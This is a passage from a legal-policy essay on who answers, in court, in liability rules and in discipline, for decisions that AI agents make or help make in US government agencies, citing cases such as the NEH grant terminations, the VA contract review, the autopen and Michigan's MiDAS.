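A log can supply evidence to the contrary, but that evidence must be strong. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an asylum seeker showed that the immigration appeals official who rejected his appeal had decided more than 50 cases that day, or about one every 11 minutes in a nine-hour day. The federal appeals court in Boston didn't accept this as proof that the official had failed to review the case, but said that evidence of systematic violations would make it a different case.

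A worked more than 6,000 times faster, so no court would believe that A had read the files. A court might still accept that A had relied on the agent's work as Wallace had relied on staff, and treat the suspensions as lawfully A's. A formal record can therefore make an act legally an official's own without showing that the official considered it.

The details of A's approval in entry 48,213 are the recipient's best evidence against the presumption, which gives agencies an incentive to record less. An agency that logged only A's name and the date would be easier to defend, at least until a court noticed that the details were missing.

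### When courts look behind the record

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) limits how much an agency can benefit from keeping a thin record. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had approved a highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but Volpe had given no findings. In court, the government offered affidavits written for the lawsuit.

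The Supreme Court presumed that Volpe had acted properly but still required a thorough review, based on the full record he had when he made the decision. Explanations written afterwards were not enough. A challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to question an official who made formal findings, but without such findings, questioning the official may be the only way to review the decision. After a trial, the lower court found that Volpe had not made the determination the law required, and the motorway was never built through the park.

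The benefits agency would probably have a written reason for each suspension, such as "wages of $2,310 exceed limit of $1,950". That looks like a finding, so a recipient who wanted to question A would first need evidence of bad faith. But the agent wrote the sentence, and A may never have seen it. Courts developed this rule for findings that an official had at least signed. If a machine writes a finding for every case, agencies could get the rule's protection with very little effort.

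Most recipients would not need to establish A's state of mind anyway. An appeals officer can look at the October pay slip, see that the wage is wrong and restore the payment, no matter who decided to stop it. Who made the decision matters more when the complaint is about the process, or when someone wants to know who should answer for all 30 errors.

### The presumption in 2025 and 2026

Courts have become less trusting of the government. By mid-September 2025, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) had counted over 35 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations. The count was over 60 by 20 November and 90 in March 2026. It includes only cases of distrust, so it doesn't show how often judges still accepted the government's word.

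The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in 2026 in *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned the President's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the law protects from removal without cause. The government argued that courts should presume the stated reason for removing her to be genuine. Chief Justice John Roberts answered for the majority that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He was quoting the Court's 2019 census decision, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which rejected a cabinet secretary's stated reason as contrived.

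Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* takes *Cook* to mean that courts may examine even a president's motives. It also acknowledges a narrower reading, that the Court only set a high standard for removing Federal Reserve governors. That reading would do little to help someone challenging a benefits decision. Under either reading, *Cook* does not abolish the presumption for routine acts by officials whom nobody accuses of lying. Lawfare points out that the presumption also spares courts confrontations with the executive that they might lose, so judges have their own reasons to keep it.

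### The autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that a president may sign a bill into law by directing someone else to affix the president's signature, including with an autopen, but may not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama first used an autopen for a bill in 2011, while in France.

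So an autopen signature can be valid or invalid depending on what happened before the machine signed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used an autopen to act without Joe Biden's approval. Biden replied that he had made the decisions. He told the New York Times that for some large groups of clemency cases, he had approved the criteria instead of each name. Aides then used the autopen on the final lists, which had changed slightly as new information came in.

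Many agencies will want something close to that from AI agents. B might approve the rule "suspend anyone whose wages exceed the limit" and leave the agent to apply it. B would then have made the rule. Whether B also made the decision on payment 217 depends on whether the law lets B delegate individual cases and, if so, whether B can delegate them to software.

The Justice Department's distinction is also useful for audit trails. Even with A's PIV card signature on the batch, an investigator would need evidence of the decision, such as A's notes or a message to B.

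### The humanities grants

Courts have examined AI and official authorship most fully in a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, drew up the final list. Neither had experience administering grants.

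Agency staff had already rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each grant related "at all" to DEI. Fox didn't define the term and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT's answers were erratic. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a project in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to choose which grants to end.

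On 7 May 2026 a federal trial judge in New York, Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled the terminations unlawful. The notices and the evidence behind them gave very different accounts:

| | Termination notice | Evidence from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The acting chairman, Michael McDonald | Fox and Cavanaugh, who rejected McDonald's request to spare some grants |
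| Who signed | McDonald | DOGE staff, who typed McDonald's name with his permission |
| Why | Agency priorities, breach of grant terms and other causes | Perceived links to DEI or to the Biden administration |
| How they chose | No explanation | Staff ratings, keyword searches and ChatGPT's answers |

The strongest piece of evidence was a 1 April email to Fox in which McDonald argued that some projects had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding them. McDonald didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He later testified that he had been "the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived. McMahon called the signature "a fig leaf".

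By law, the agency's chairperson had power over these grants, and no statute gave DOGE any. McMahon therefore held that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate them. She also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment, by penalising viewpoints and political associations, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, by using race, sex, religion and similar traits to choose which grants to terminate.

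McMahon held that the government could not blame the software for the discrimination, because AI classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes once officials adopt them as part of an official act. In her account, Fox and Cavanaugh made the decision, not ChatGPT, because they chose the question, accepted the answers and overruled the person whose name was on the letters.

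It isn't clear how the court would have ruled if McDonald had run the prompts himself and approved the list. The argument that the wrong people had decided would have been much weaker, since an agency head may take outside advice. The constitutional violations would have remained, because a decision can be illegal even when a genuine signature establishes who exercised the power.

The plaintiffs had to sue to learn any of this. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision (23, by the count in Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*), and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more. Some messages on Signal, an encrypted app, had been deleted automatically, but McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone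 meant to keep evidence from them.

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The ruling may be vulnerable because McMahon decided without a trial who had made the decision, despite McDonald's testimony. The emails make that testimony hard to believe, but an appeals court could still find that a judge should not have resolved the question on the written record.

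### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Another DOGE project used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the health system for veterans. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had written a program that sent the opening pages of each contract to an AI model. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

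The program made serious mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Lavingia acknowledged errors and told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. By then, the department had ended nearly 600 contracts in all.

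Those figures don't show that the AI decided anything. The department might have cancelled the two dozen for other reasons, and it didn't cancel most of what the model flagged. Lavingia has also written that DOGE had no direct authority, and that agency heads made the real decisions and let DOGE be the "fall guy". In the humanities case, by contrast, outsiders decided under an agency head's name.

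Lavingia has an obvious interest in that version, and there is much less evidence to test it. In June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate, but the public account still rests mainly on Lavingia's statements and on documents that ProPublica obtained. Nobody has published sworn testimony like the testimony that exposed McDonald's role.

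Federal purchasing rules give contracting officers the power to end a contract, so an investigator would start with those officers. Useful evidence would show what the officer received for each cancelled contract, including whether it was the contract itself or only the model's label, and whether the officer ever rejected a recommendation. The officer's name on a cancellation notice would not establish these facts.

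### AI in rulemaking and the duty to give reasons

Agencies also make rules that apply to everyone, and for these it matters less legally who wrote the text. Staff have always drafted rules for officials to sign. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment and explain the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments.

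The main test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. The Reagan administration had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it had come to doubt that the seat belts would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

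Some agencies want AI to do much of this work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that a presentation to staff suggested Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the rules didn't have to be perfect: "We want good enough." By July, there was growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026).

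AI could improve rules in some ways. A model can read 50,000 comments in an afternoon and find one that a tired employee might miss, such as a comment from an engineer who has spotted a flaw. But if the model leaves that comment out of its summary, the agency will fail to answer it and may lose in court, where the software's mistake would be no defence.

Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, which is meant to stop government lawyers from inventing better ones later. But an agency can use a language model to write a fluent justification for almost any conclusion before issuing the rule. That justification would meet the timing requirement even if it had played no part in anyone's thinking.

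The 2019 census case offers some protection, because the Court insisted on genuine reasons. A prompt such as "write a justification for repealing this rule" could be good evidence that the decision came before the reasons. It wouldn't be conclusive, since officials often settle on a policy and then ask staff to write it up. Challengers may also struggle to get the prompt, because agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal deliberations. McMahon ordered disclosure in the humanities case only after it became clear that the official record left out how anyone had chosen the grants.

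McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had supplied DEI rationales because the repeated questions suggested that Fox wanted them. She had no test to confirm this, and ChatGPT didn't always supply one, since it answered no for the West Texas project. The suspicion is still reasonable, and an agency that asks a model for reasons to repeal a rule should expect the model to produce them.

### Whether an agent counts as a subordinate

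The easiest way to fit agents into this law is to treat their output like a recommendation from junior staff. *Morgan* already allows subordinates to sift the evidence, and no agency head could personally decide millions of benefit cases. This approach also keeps responsibility inside the agency, because if A adopts the agent's list, it becomes the agency's list, and nobody can tell the recipient that the computer made the decision.

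But courts trust subordinates for reasons that don't carry over to software. A caseworker swears an oath, can refuse an unlawful instruction and can testify about why a file looked wrong, whereas wage-agent-07 can't be put under oath. The agent's errors are also less independent. Ten caseworkers who each misread a few wage files will make different mistakes, while one agent may make the same mistake in every file of the same kind. A supervisor who spot-checks each caseworker learns about ten people's judgement, but a single unnoticed flaw in the agent can affect every batch.

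An outside vendor trains the model and can change it, perhaps without anyone at the agency noticing. In that respect, the agent is more like the state regulators in the telephone case than like a caseworker.

Australian law has addressed the question more directly. Its social security legislation allows computer programs to make certain decisions and treats these as decisions of the responsible official. No such law applied in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where a tax official had used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to waive a man's interest charges. A majority of the Federal Court held that there had been no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The man had relied on the letter and still owed the interest. A strict rule about human authorship can therefore hurt the people it seems to protect, by letting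 an agency disown letters produced with its software.

American courts could avoid that result by treating the agent's output differently depending on who relies on it. When a citizen complains, the output should count as the agency's own, as McMahon held. When the agency claims that an official exercised judgement, the output should count only as outside advice, and the agency should have to show that the official did more than simply approve it. This would be somewhat unfair to agencies whose officials had worked carefully but left no record of it. Agencies could protect themselves by recording which files the official opened and which recommendations the official rejected.

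Under this approach, the suspension of payment 217 would be the agency's act from the moment the payment stopped, so the agency would have to correct it. The agency could not defend the suspension as A's considered decision without evidence that A had looked at the case.

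## Who can be made to pay or be disciplined

Correcting the suspension would return the recipient's money, but it wouldn't cover late fees on the rent, and nobody at the agency would lose anything. The argument's sixth premise is that the law imposes consequences on the named person for their part in what happened. Official A, Executive B, the agency or the vendor might each be held responsible, and a claimant or employer would have to prove something different against each.

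### Officials who must repay

Federal certifying officials are already financially liable for improper payments they certify. Before the Treasury pays a bill, a certifying official in the spending agency must certify the voucher, the document that requests the payment. *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* (31 U.S.C. § 3528) makes that official responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. The official must repay the government if an inaccurate certificate led to a wrong payment, if a law prohibited the payment, or if the government didn't owe it.

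This liability doesn't depend on fault. It arises as soon as the money goes out, according to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a standard manual on federal spending. Neither a superior's order nor a heavy workload is a defence. The government can pursue the official before pursuing whoever received the money.

Fault matters at the next stage, when the official asks for relief. The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, excuse an official who relied on official records, did not know the correct information, and could not have discovered it "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The Comptroller General can also excuse an official if the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it.

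GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) illustrates the first ground. A program officer at the National Science Foundation had entered the wrong institution's code in an automated payment system, and the money went to the wrong contractor. GAO excused the certifying officer because he or she could not reasonably have found the mistake. GAO denied relief in *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore--Request for Relief of Financial Liability* (2007). Elmore, who worked for the Defense Logistics Agency, had certified four improper purchase card payments, and GAO found that he had not acted in good faith.

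The Justice Department concluded in 1991 that letting GAO grant relief violates the separation of powers. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training* therefore tells officials to apply through their own agency. So the agency that bought the software and set the caseload may also decide whether its employee has to pay for the resulting loss.

Officials can be liable for far more than they could repay. In 1977, a Department of Transportation employee stole more than $850,000 by adding his own name to six vouchers for mass transit grants. The certifying officer had either overlooked a private individual on a list of transit agencies or failed to check that the amounts added up. GAO told the department to collect from the officer whatever it did not recover from the thief. In its manual, GAO concedes that nobody expects to recover several hundred thousand dollars this way,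 but argues that having to repay even part of a loss deters carelessness.

### Certifying what a computer has calculated

Congress designed these rules for officials who could examine each voucher. An official who certifies a payroll today may approve a single total covering millions of dollars in salaries, with no practical way to check each one. In *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments* (1980), the interagency Joint Financial Management Improvement Program concluded that officials had to rely on the systems and therefore needed assurance that someone had tested the controls.

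When an official seeks relief from liability for an error in an automated system, GAO considers whether relying on that system was reasonable. GAO's manual recommends reviewing the system at least once a year, with interim checks after major changes. Agencies should give the results to certifying officials.

GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and ...* (2002) applied this test to a new attendance system for airport screeners. The screeners would swipe a card, a supervisor would approve their hours, and one senior official would then approve the records for an entire airport, possibly 1,000 at a time. Four certifying officers worried about relying on the senior official's approval. GAO replied that the technology "does not alter the basic concepts of accountability". The senior official didn't need personal knowledge of each screener's hours, because the supervisors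 had it. TSA also planned to keep the original clock times and a record of every change.

A screen of totals is therefore not automatically a problem. GAO's *Coast Guard--Electronic Certification Procedures* (2005) describes how a Coast Guard certifying officer confirms only the number of vouchers in a schedule and their combined value. But certifying officers have already answered for the individual vouchers. In the benefits agency, the agent's comparison replaces the supervisor who saw the screener arrive, so an official who certified the agent's batches would depend on tests of the agent. Tests done before the vendor changed the model might not be enough.

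Checking only a sample of vouchers can also protect an official from liability. GAO ruled in 1963 that sampling did not give this protection, but Congress changed the law a year later. An agency head may prescribe a sampling plan for vouchers up to a limit that GAO sets ($2,500 in the 2006 manual). Officials who follow the plan in good faith are not liable for errors in the vouchers it left unexamined, provided the agency diligently tries to recover the money from the recipients.

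### Thirty wrong payments

Section 3528 protects the Treasury but gives no remedy to the 30 people whose payments stopped. Suppose instead that Wage-agent-07 approves 400 monthly payments of $900 each, including 30 to people who earn too much to qualify. A, now a certifying official, certifies the whole $360,000 batch after 40 seconds. Once the money goes out, A owes the government the $27,000 paid to those 30 people.

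Whether A gets relief depends on what A could have found out:

- If the employers reported the higher wages only after the payments, no amount of diligence would have revealed the errors, and A should get relief.
- If the agency had the correct wages but the agent read an old file, A would need a good reason for trusting the agent, such as a recent test showing that it checked for corrections.
- If earlier audits had shown A that 7.5 per cent of the agent's approvals were wrong, A would struggle to show diligence.
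- If A checked 40 cases under an authorised sampling plan, A would be safe for the other 360. But if A found three errors in the sample and certified the rest without asking why, it would be hard to call that good faith.

The second ground for relief wouldn't help, since the government gets nothing in return for an overpaid benefit.

A detailed log could help A. The file's hash would prove which wage data the agent had, and a link to the latest test report would help show that A had reason to trust the agent. Missing records hurt the official because GAO expects the official to establish that a payment was proper, but they can help an agency in court, where the presumption of regularity applies.

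A might lose that evidence while still facing a possible claim. The government generally has three years to raise a charge, or longer for fraud or other crimes, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Case study 1*. If the only copy of the agent's log is a security record, the agency may delete it after 30 months.

### Extending the model to agents

Agencies can't, on their own, make whoever approves an agent's actions pay for its mistakes. GAO advised in 1990 that shifting strict liability to another employee requires a statute. Congress passed one for the Defense Department in 2002, which lets the Secretary of Defense designate, in writing, employees who supply information, data or services on which a certifying official directly relies. These "departmental accountable officials" have to repay a wrong payment only if it resulted from their fault or negligence. Their liability is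 joint and several, so the government can collect the whole loss from any one liable person.

The Department of Defense's *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022) suggested several candidates for designation as accountable officials, including staff who determine whether someone is eligible for a payment, but did not make appointments mandatory. It required the administrators of automated payment systems to maintain the integrity of the data but did not list them as accountable officials. However, the word "services" in the statute might cover someone who runs an AI agent.

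If civilian agencies had the same power, A might share liability for the $27,000 with a custodian who carelessly let the agent read an old file. B would probably still not be liable, because setting a caseload doesn't provide information, data or a service that A relies on to certify a payment.

The model fits wrong payments because they have exact amounts, unlike a leaked case file. The scale of an agent's work is also a problem, because at 30 wrong payments per working day, A's potential debt would grow by $27,000 a day, or $6.75 million in a year of 250 working days. Few people who understood those terms would take the job unless they were almost certain to be relieved of the debt, and then the threat of debt would hardly influence them.

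Certifying officials' powers may be more worth copying than their personal liability. These officials can refuse to certify and can take a legal question directly to GAO, bypassing their agency's lawyers. GAO's *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (1975) describes following GAO's advance decision as the official's only complete protection. The Justice Department's position makes that protection less secure. A has no comparable right when approving suspensions. Congress could give people in A's position the right to see the agent's test results and to refuse a batch, without making them pay for errors they couldn't have found.

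Independent checks also help. The White House's *Protecting America’s Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, a March 2025 executive order, directed agencies to meet new Treasury requirements before they certify payments. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* reports that one such check has screened over 885 million payments worth nearly $2.7 trillion. That check would catch a payment to a dead person, but not one based on an outdated wage.

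### Contracts an agent might make

Agents could also commit the government to spending money. Normally only a contracting officer can do that, within the limits of a written certificate called a warrant. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government representative told Idaho farmers that the government would insure their reseeded wheat, although a regulation excluded it. The crop failed, and the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority.

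Suppose a federal agency's AI purchasing agent emails a supplier to accept a $40,000 software renewal. The supplier couldn't enforce the deal unless a contracting officer with sufficient authority had approved or later ratified it. A log linking the email to that officer's approval would help the supplier, which might otherwise bear the loss. Private companies have less protection than the government. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

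### Suing the government for negligence

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for an injury or loss caused by a federal employee's negligence, if a private person would be liable under state law in similar circumstances. An AI agent isn't an employee, and the Act excludes contractors, so the claimant has to identify a human employee who was negligent.

Suppose an agent at a federal hospital cancels a patient's follow-up scan, and a tumour grows unnoticed. The patient might learn from the log that a nurse approved the cancellation without opening the chart, or that a manager let the agent cancel scans.

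The patient would then have to overcome the Act's exception for discretionary functions, which protects judgements based on public policy. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court first asks whether the employee had a choice. If hospital rules required the nurse to open the chart, the nurse had no choice, and a log proving the nurse hadn't opened it would defeat the exception. If the employee did have a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves policy, such as weighing cost against service. The manager's decision to automate cancellations could well qualify. The exception may therefore protect people like B, who have the most control, more than people like A.

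The recipient of payment 217 would have a weaker claim than the patient. State law often doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A comparable private case is also hard to find, because private companies don't run public benefit programmes.

### Suing the official

The Westfall Act of 1988 protects federal employees from personal lawsuits over ordinary negligence within the scope of their jobs. The United States takes the employee's place as defendant.

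That statute allows claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal agents for damages over an unlawful search, but it has since ruled out most such suits. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), which resembles the benefits case, officials had wrongly cut off people's disability benefits, leaving some without income for months. The Court refused to let the recipients sue the officials for damages because Congress had already created a system for restoring benefits. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), plaintiffs after *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) are generally "out of luck" unless Congress has specifically authorised their claim.

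Even a permitted claim might fail because of qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A claimant must also prove what each official personally did, so B wouldn't be liable just for being A's superior. An audit trail could help show who did what, but it can't create a right to sue.

### Damages for inaccurate records

The Privacy Act fits payment 217 better. It requires agencies that use records to make decisions about people to keep those records accurate and current enough for the decisions to be fair. Someone harmed by a decision based on a record that falls short of this standard can sue the agency, but not its employees, if the failure was "intentional or willful". A successful claimant receives actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000, plus legal costs.

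Courts generally look for something worse than gross negligence, so carelessness isn't enough. Entry 48,213 proves that the wage was wrong but not that anyone knew, so the recipient would need other documents, such as audits warning B that the agent kept using outdated files. Under *Doe v. Chao* (2004), a claimant must also prove some actual damages to get even the $1,000, and *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) limits those damages to financial losses, which would include late fees on the rent but not weeks of worry.

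The Act also restricts computer matching. An agency that checks who qualifies for a benefit by comparing its computerised records with those of a state or another federal agency generally may not cut anyone off until it has independently verified the result and given the person notice and time to object. If the wage file came from a state under such a programme, suspending benefits the morning after an overnight match would probably be unlawful, however carefully A read the batch. Evidence that managers knew the rule and ignored it would also help show that the violation was wilful.

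### Discipline

The log is more useful for discipline, because an employer doesn't need a victim or a financial loss to discipline someone. To dismiss or demote most permanent federal employees for misconduct, or suspend them for more than 14 days, an agency must prove the charge and show that the action promotes "the efficiency of the service". The employee gets notice and a chance to reply, and can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Probationary employees have much less protection.

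If A was instructed to open every file, the 40 seconds would be nearly conclusive evidence that A disobeyed. If A also ticked a box labeled "I have reviewed every case", the agency might charge A with making a false statement, but it would have to prove intent to deceive.

A's best defence would be the caseload. Since *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the board has decided whether a penalty is reasonable by considering factors such as how clear the rule was, any mitigating circumstances and how the agency treated others for the same offence. The audit trail might show that twelve colleagues approved their batches just as quickly and that nobody had objected for months.

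The agency could discipline B too, for example for ignoring warnings about the workload. But its leaders choose whom to charge, and an outsider such as the recipient can't force them to charge anyone. Agency leaders can also use performance appraisals, which GAO mentioned in 1990 as an alternative to financial liability. An appraisal could hold B to a target for the agent's error rate, whereas a misconduct charge requires a specific offence.

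### The vendor

To sue a vendor for breach of contract, the agency must show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract. For payment 217, the model correctly compared the two numbers it received, so a log identifying the wage file and the model version would help the vendor's defence. The same log would help the agency if an update had made the agent ignore corrections and the contract required the agent to check for them. If the vendor had knowingly lied about its tests to get paid, the government could seek triple damages under the False Claims Act.

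A recipient has no contract with the vendor and would usually have to rely on state law, where purely financial losses raise the same difficulty. The vendor might also argue that it built what the government ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military helicopter case, the Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts disagree about how far this defence extends beyond military equipment.

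Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Denying AI companies special protection wouldn't remove the obstacles that the recipient of payment 217 already faces.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

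Several of these routes were tried in Michigan after the state unemployment agency's software falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the agency introduced in October 2013, used logic trees, not a language model. Claimants could be found to have committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Many people had never seen the questionnaire, because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used. The state demanded the benefits back, plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

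The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its cases. IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 of the findings by itself, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. People had some involvement in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent, or about 9,900, were wrong. The lower error rate when people were involved may partly reflect different kinds of cases.

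Five claimants sued in federal court for violations of due process. By the time the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on summary judgment in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the defendants were five officials and two vendors, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. A third vendor, SAS Institute, was no longer a defendant. Two of the officials, Steven Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, appealed on immunity grounds, and the Sixth Circuit granted both qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). There seems to be no public judgment ordering any of the vendors to pay.

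The claim against the agency itself was more successful. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), three claimants sought damages under the state constitution on behalf of everyone in their position. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them by four votes to three, and about 40,000 workers could sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The ruling allows damages for constitutional violations unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The court also rejected governmental immunity as a defence, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

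Three months later, and seven years after the agency switched off the automatic findings, the state agreed to settle for $20 million. That would be $500 for each of the 40,000 workers, though fewer people shared the money. The state had already refunded about $21 million it had wrongly collected. Taxpayers therefore paid most of what the claimants recovered.

Victims of a similar federal system would find it harder to get damages. The Michigan claimants could sue state officials under a civil rights statute that has no equivalent for federal officials. They could also seek damages under the state constitution, while federal courts now almost always refuse such damages under the US Constitution. Records showing which findings a person had helped make allowed MiDAS's poor performance to be measured, but they couldn't remove an official's immunity.

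The table compares the main routes in the federal benefits case.

| Who might bear the consequences | Legal standard | Role of the log | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying official | Strict liability for a wrong payment, with relief for reasonable diligence | Identifies the certifier and may support relief | Applies only to payments; losses can exceed anyone's means |
| Defense accountable official | Fault or negligence in supplying information, data or services | Traces the error to its source | Requires written designation; covers only the Defense Department |
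| Official A, through discipline | Proven misconduct and a reasonable penalty | Strong evidence of what A did and how quickly | The caseload and colleagues' similar conduct |
| Official A, through a lawsuit | Violation of the Constitution | Shows A's personal involvement | No claim for damages in most cases, and qualified immunity |
| Executive B | B's own misconduct or constitutional violation | Little, unless it records B's decisions | Leaders may choose not to act; B isn't liable just for being A's superior |
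| Agency, for negligence | An employee's negligence under state law | Helps to find the employee and any broken rule | Discretionary functions and purely financial losses |
| Agency, under the Privacy Act | Intentional or wilful failure to keep accurate records | Proves which wage the agent used | Proof of wilfulness and financial loss |
| Vendor | Breach of contract, or fault under state law | Separates model errors from bad data | Contract terms, purely financial losses and the contractor defence |
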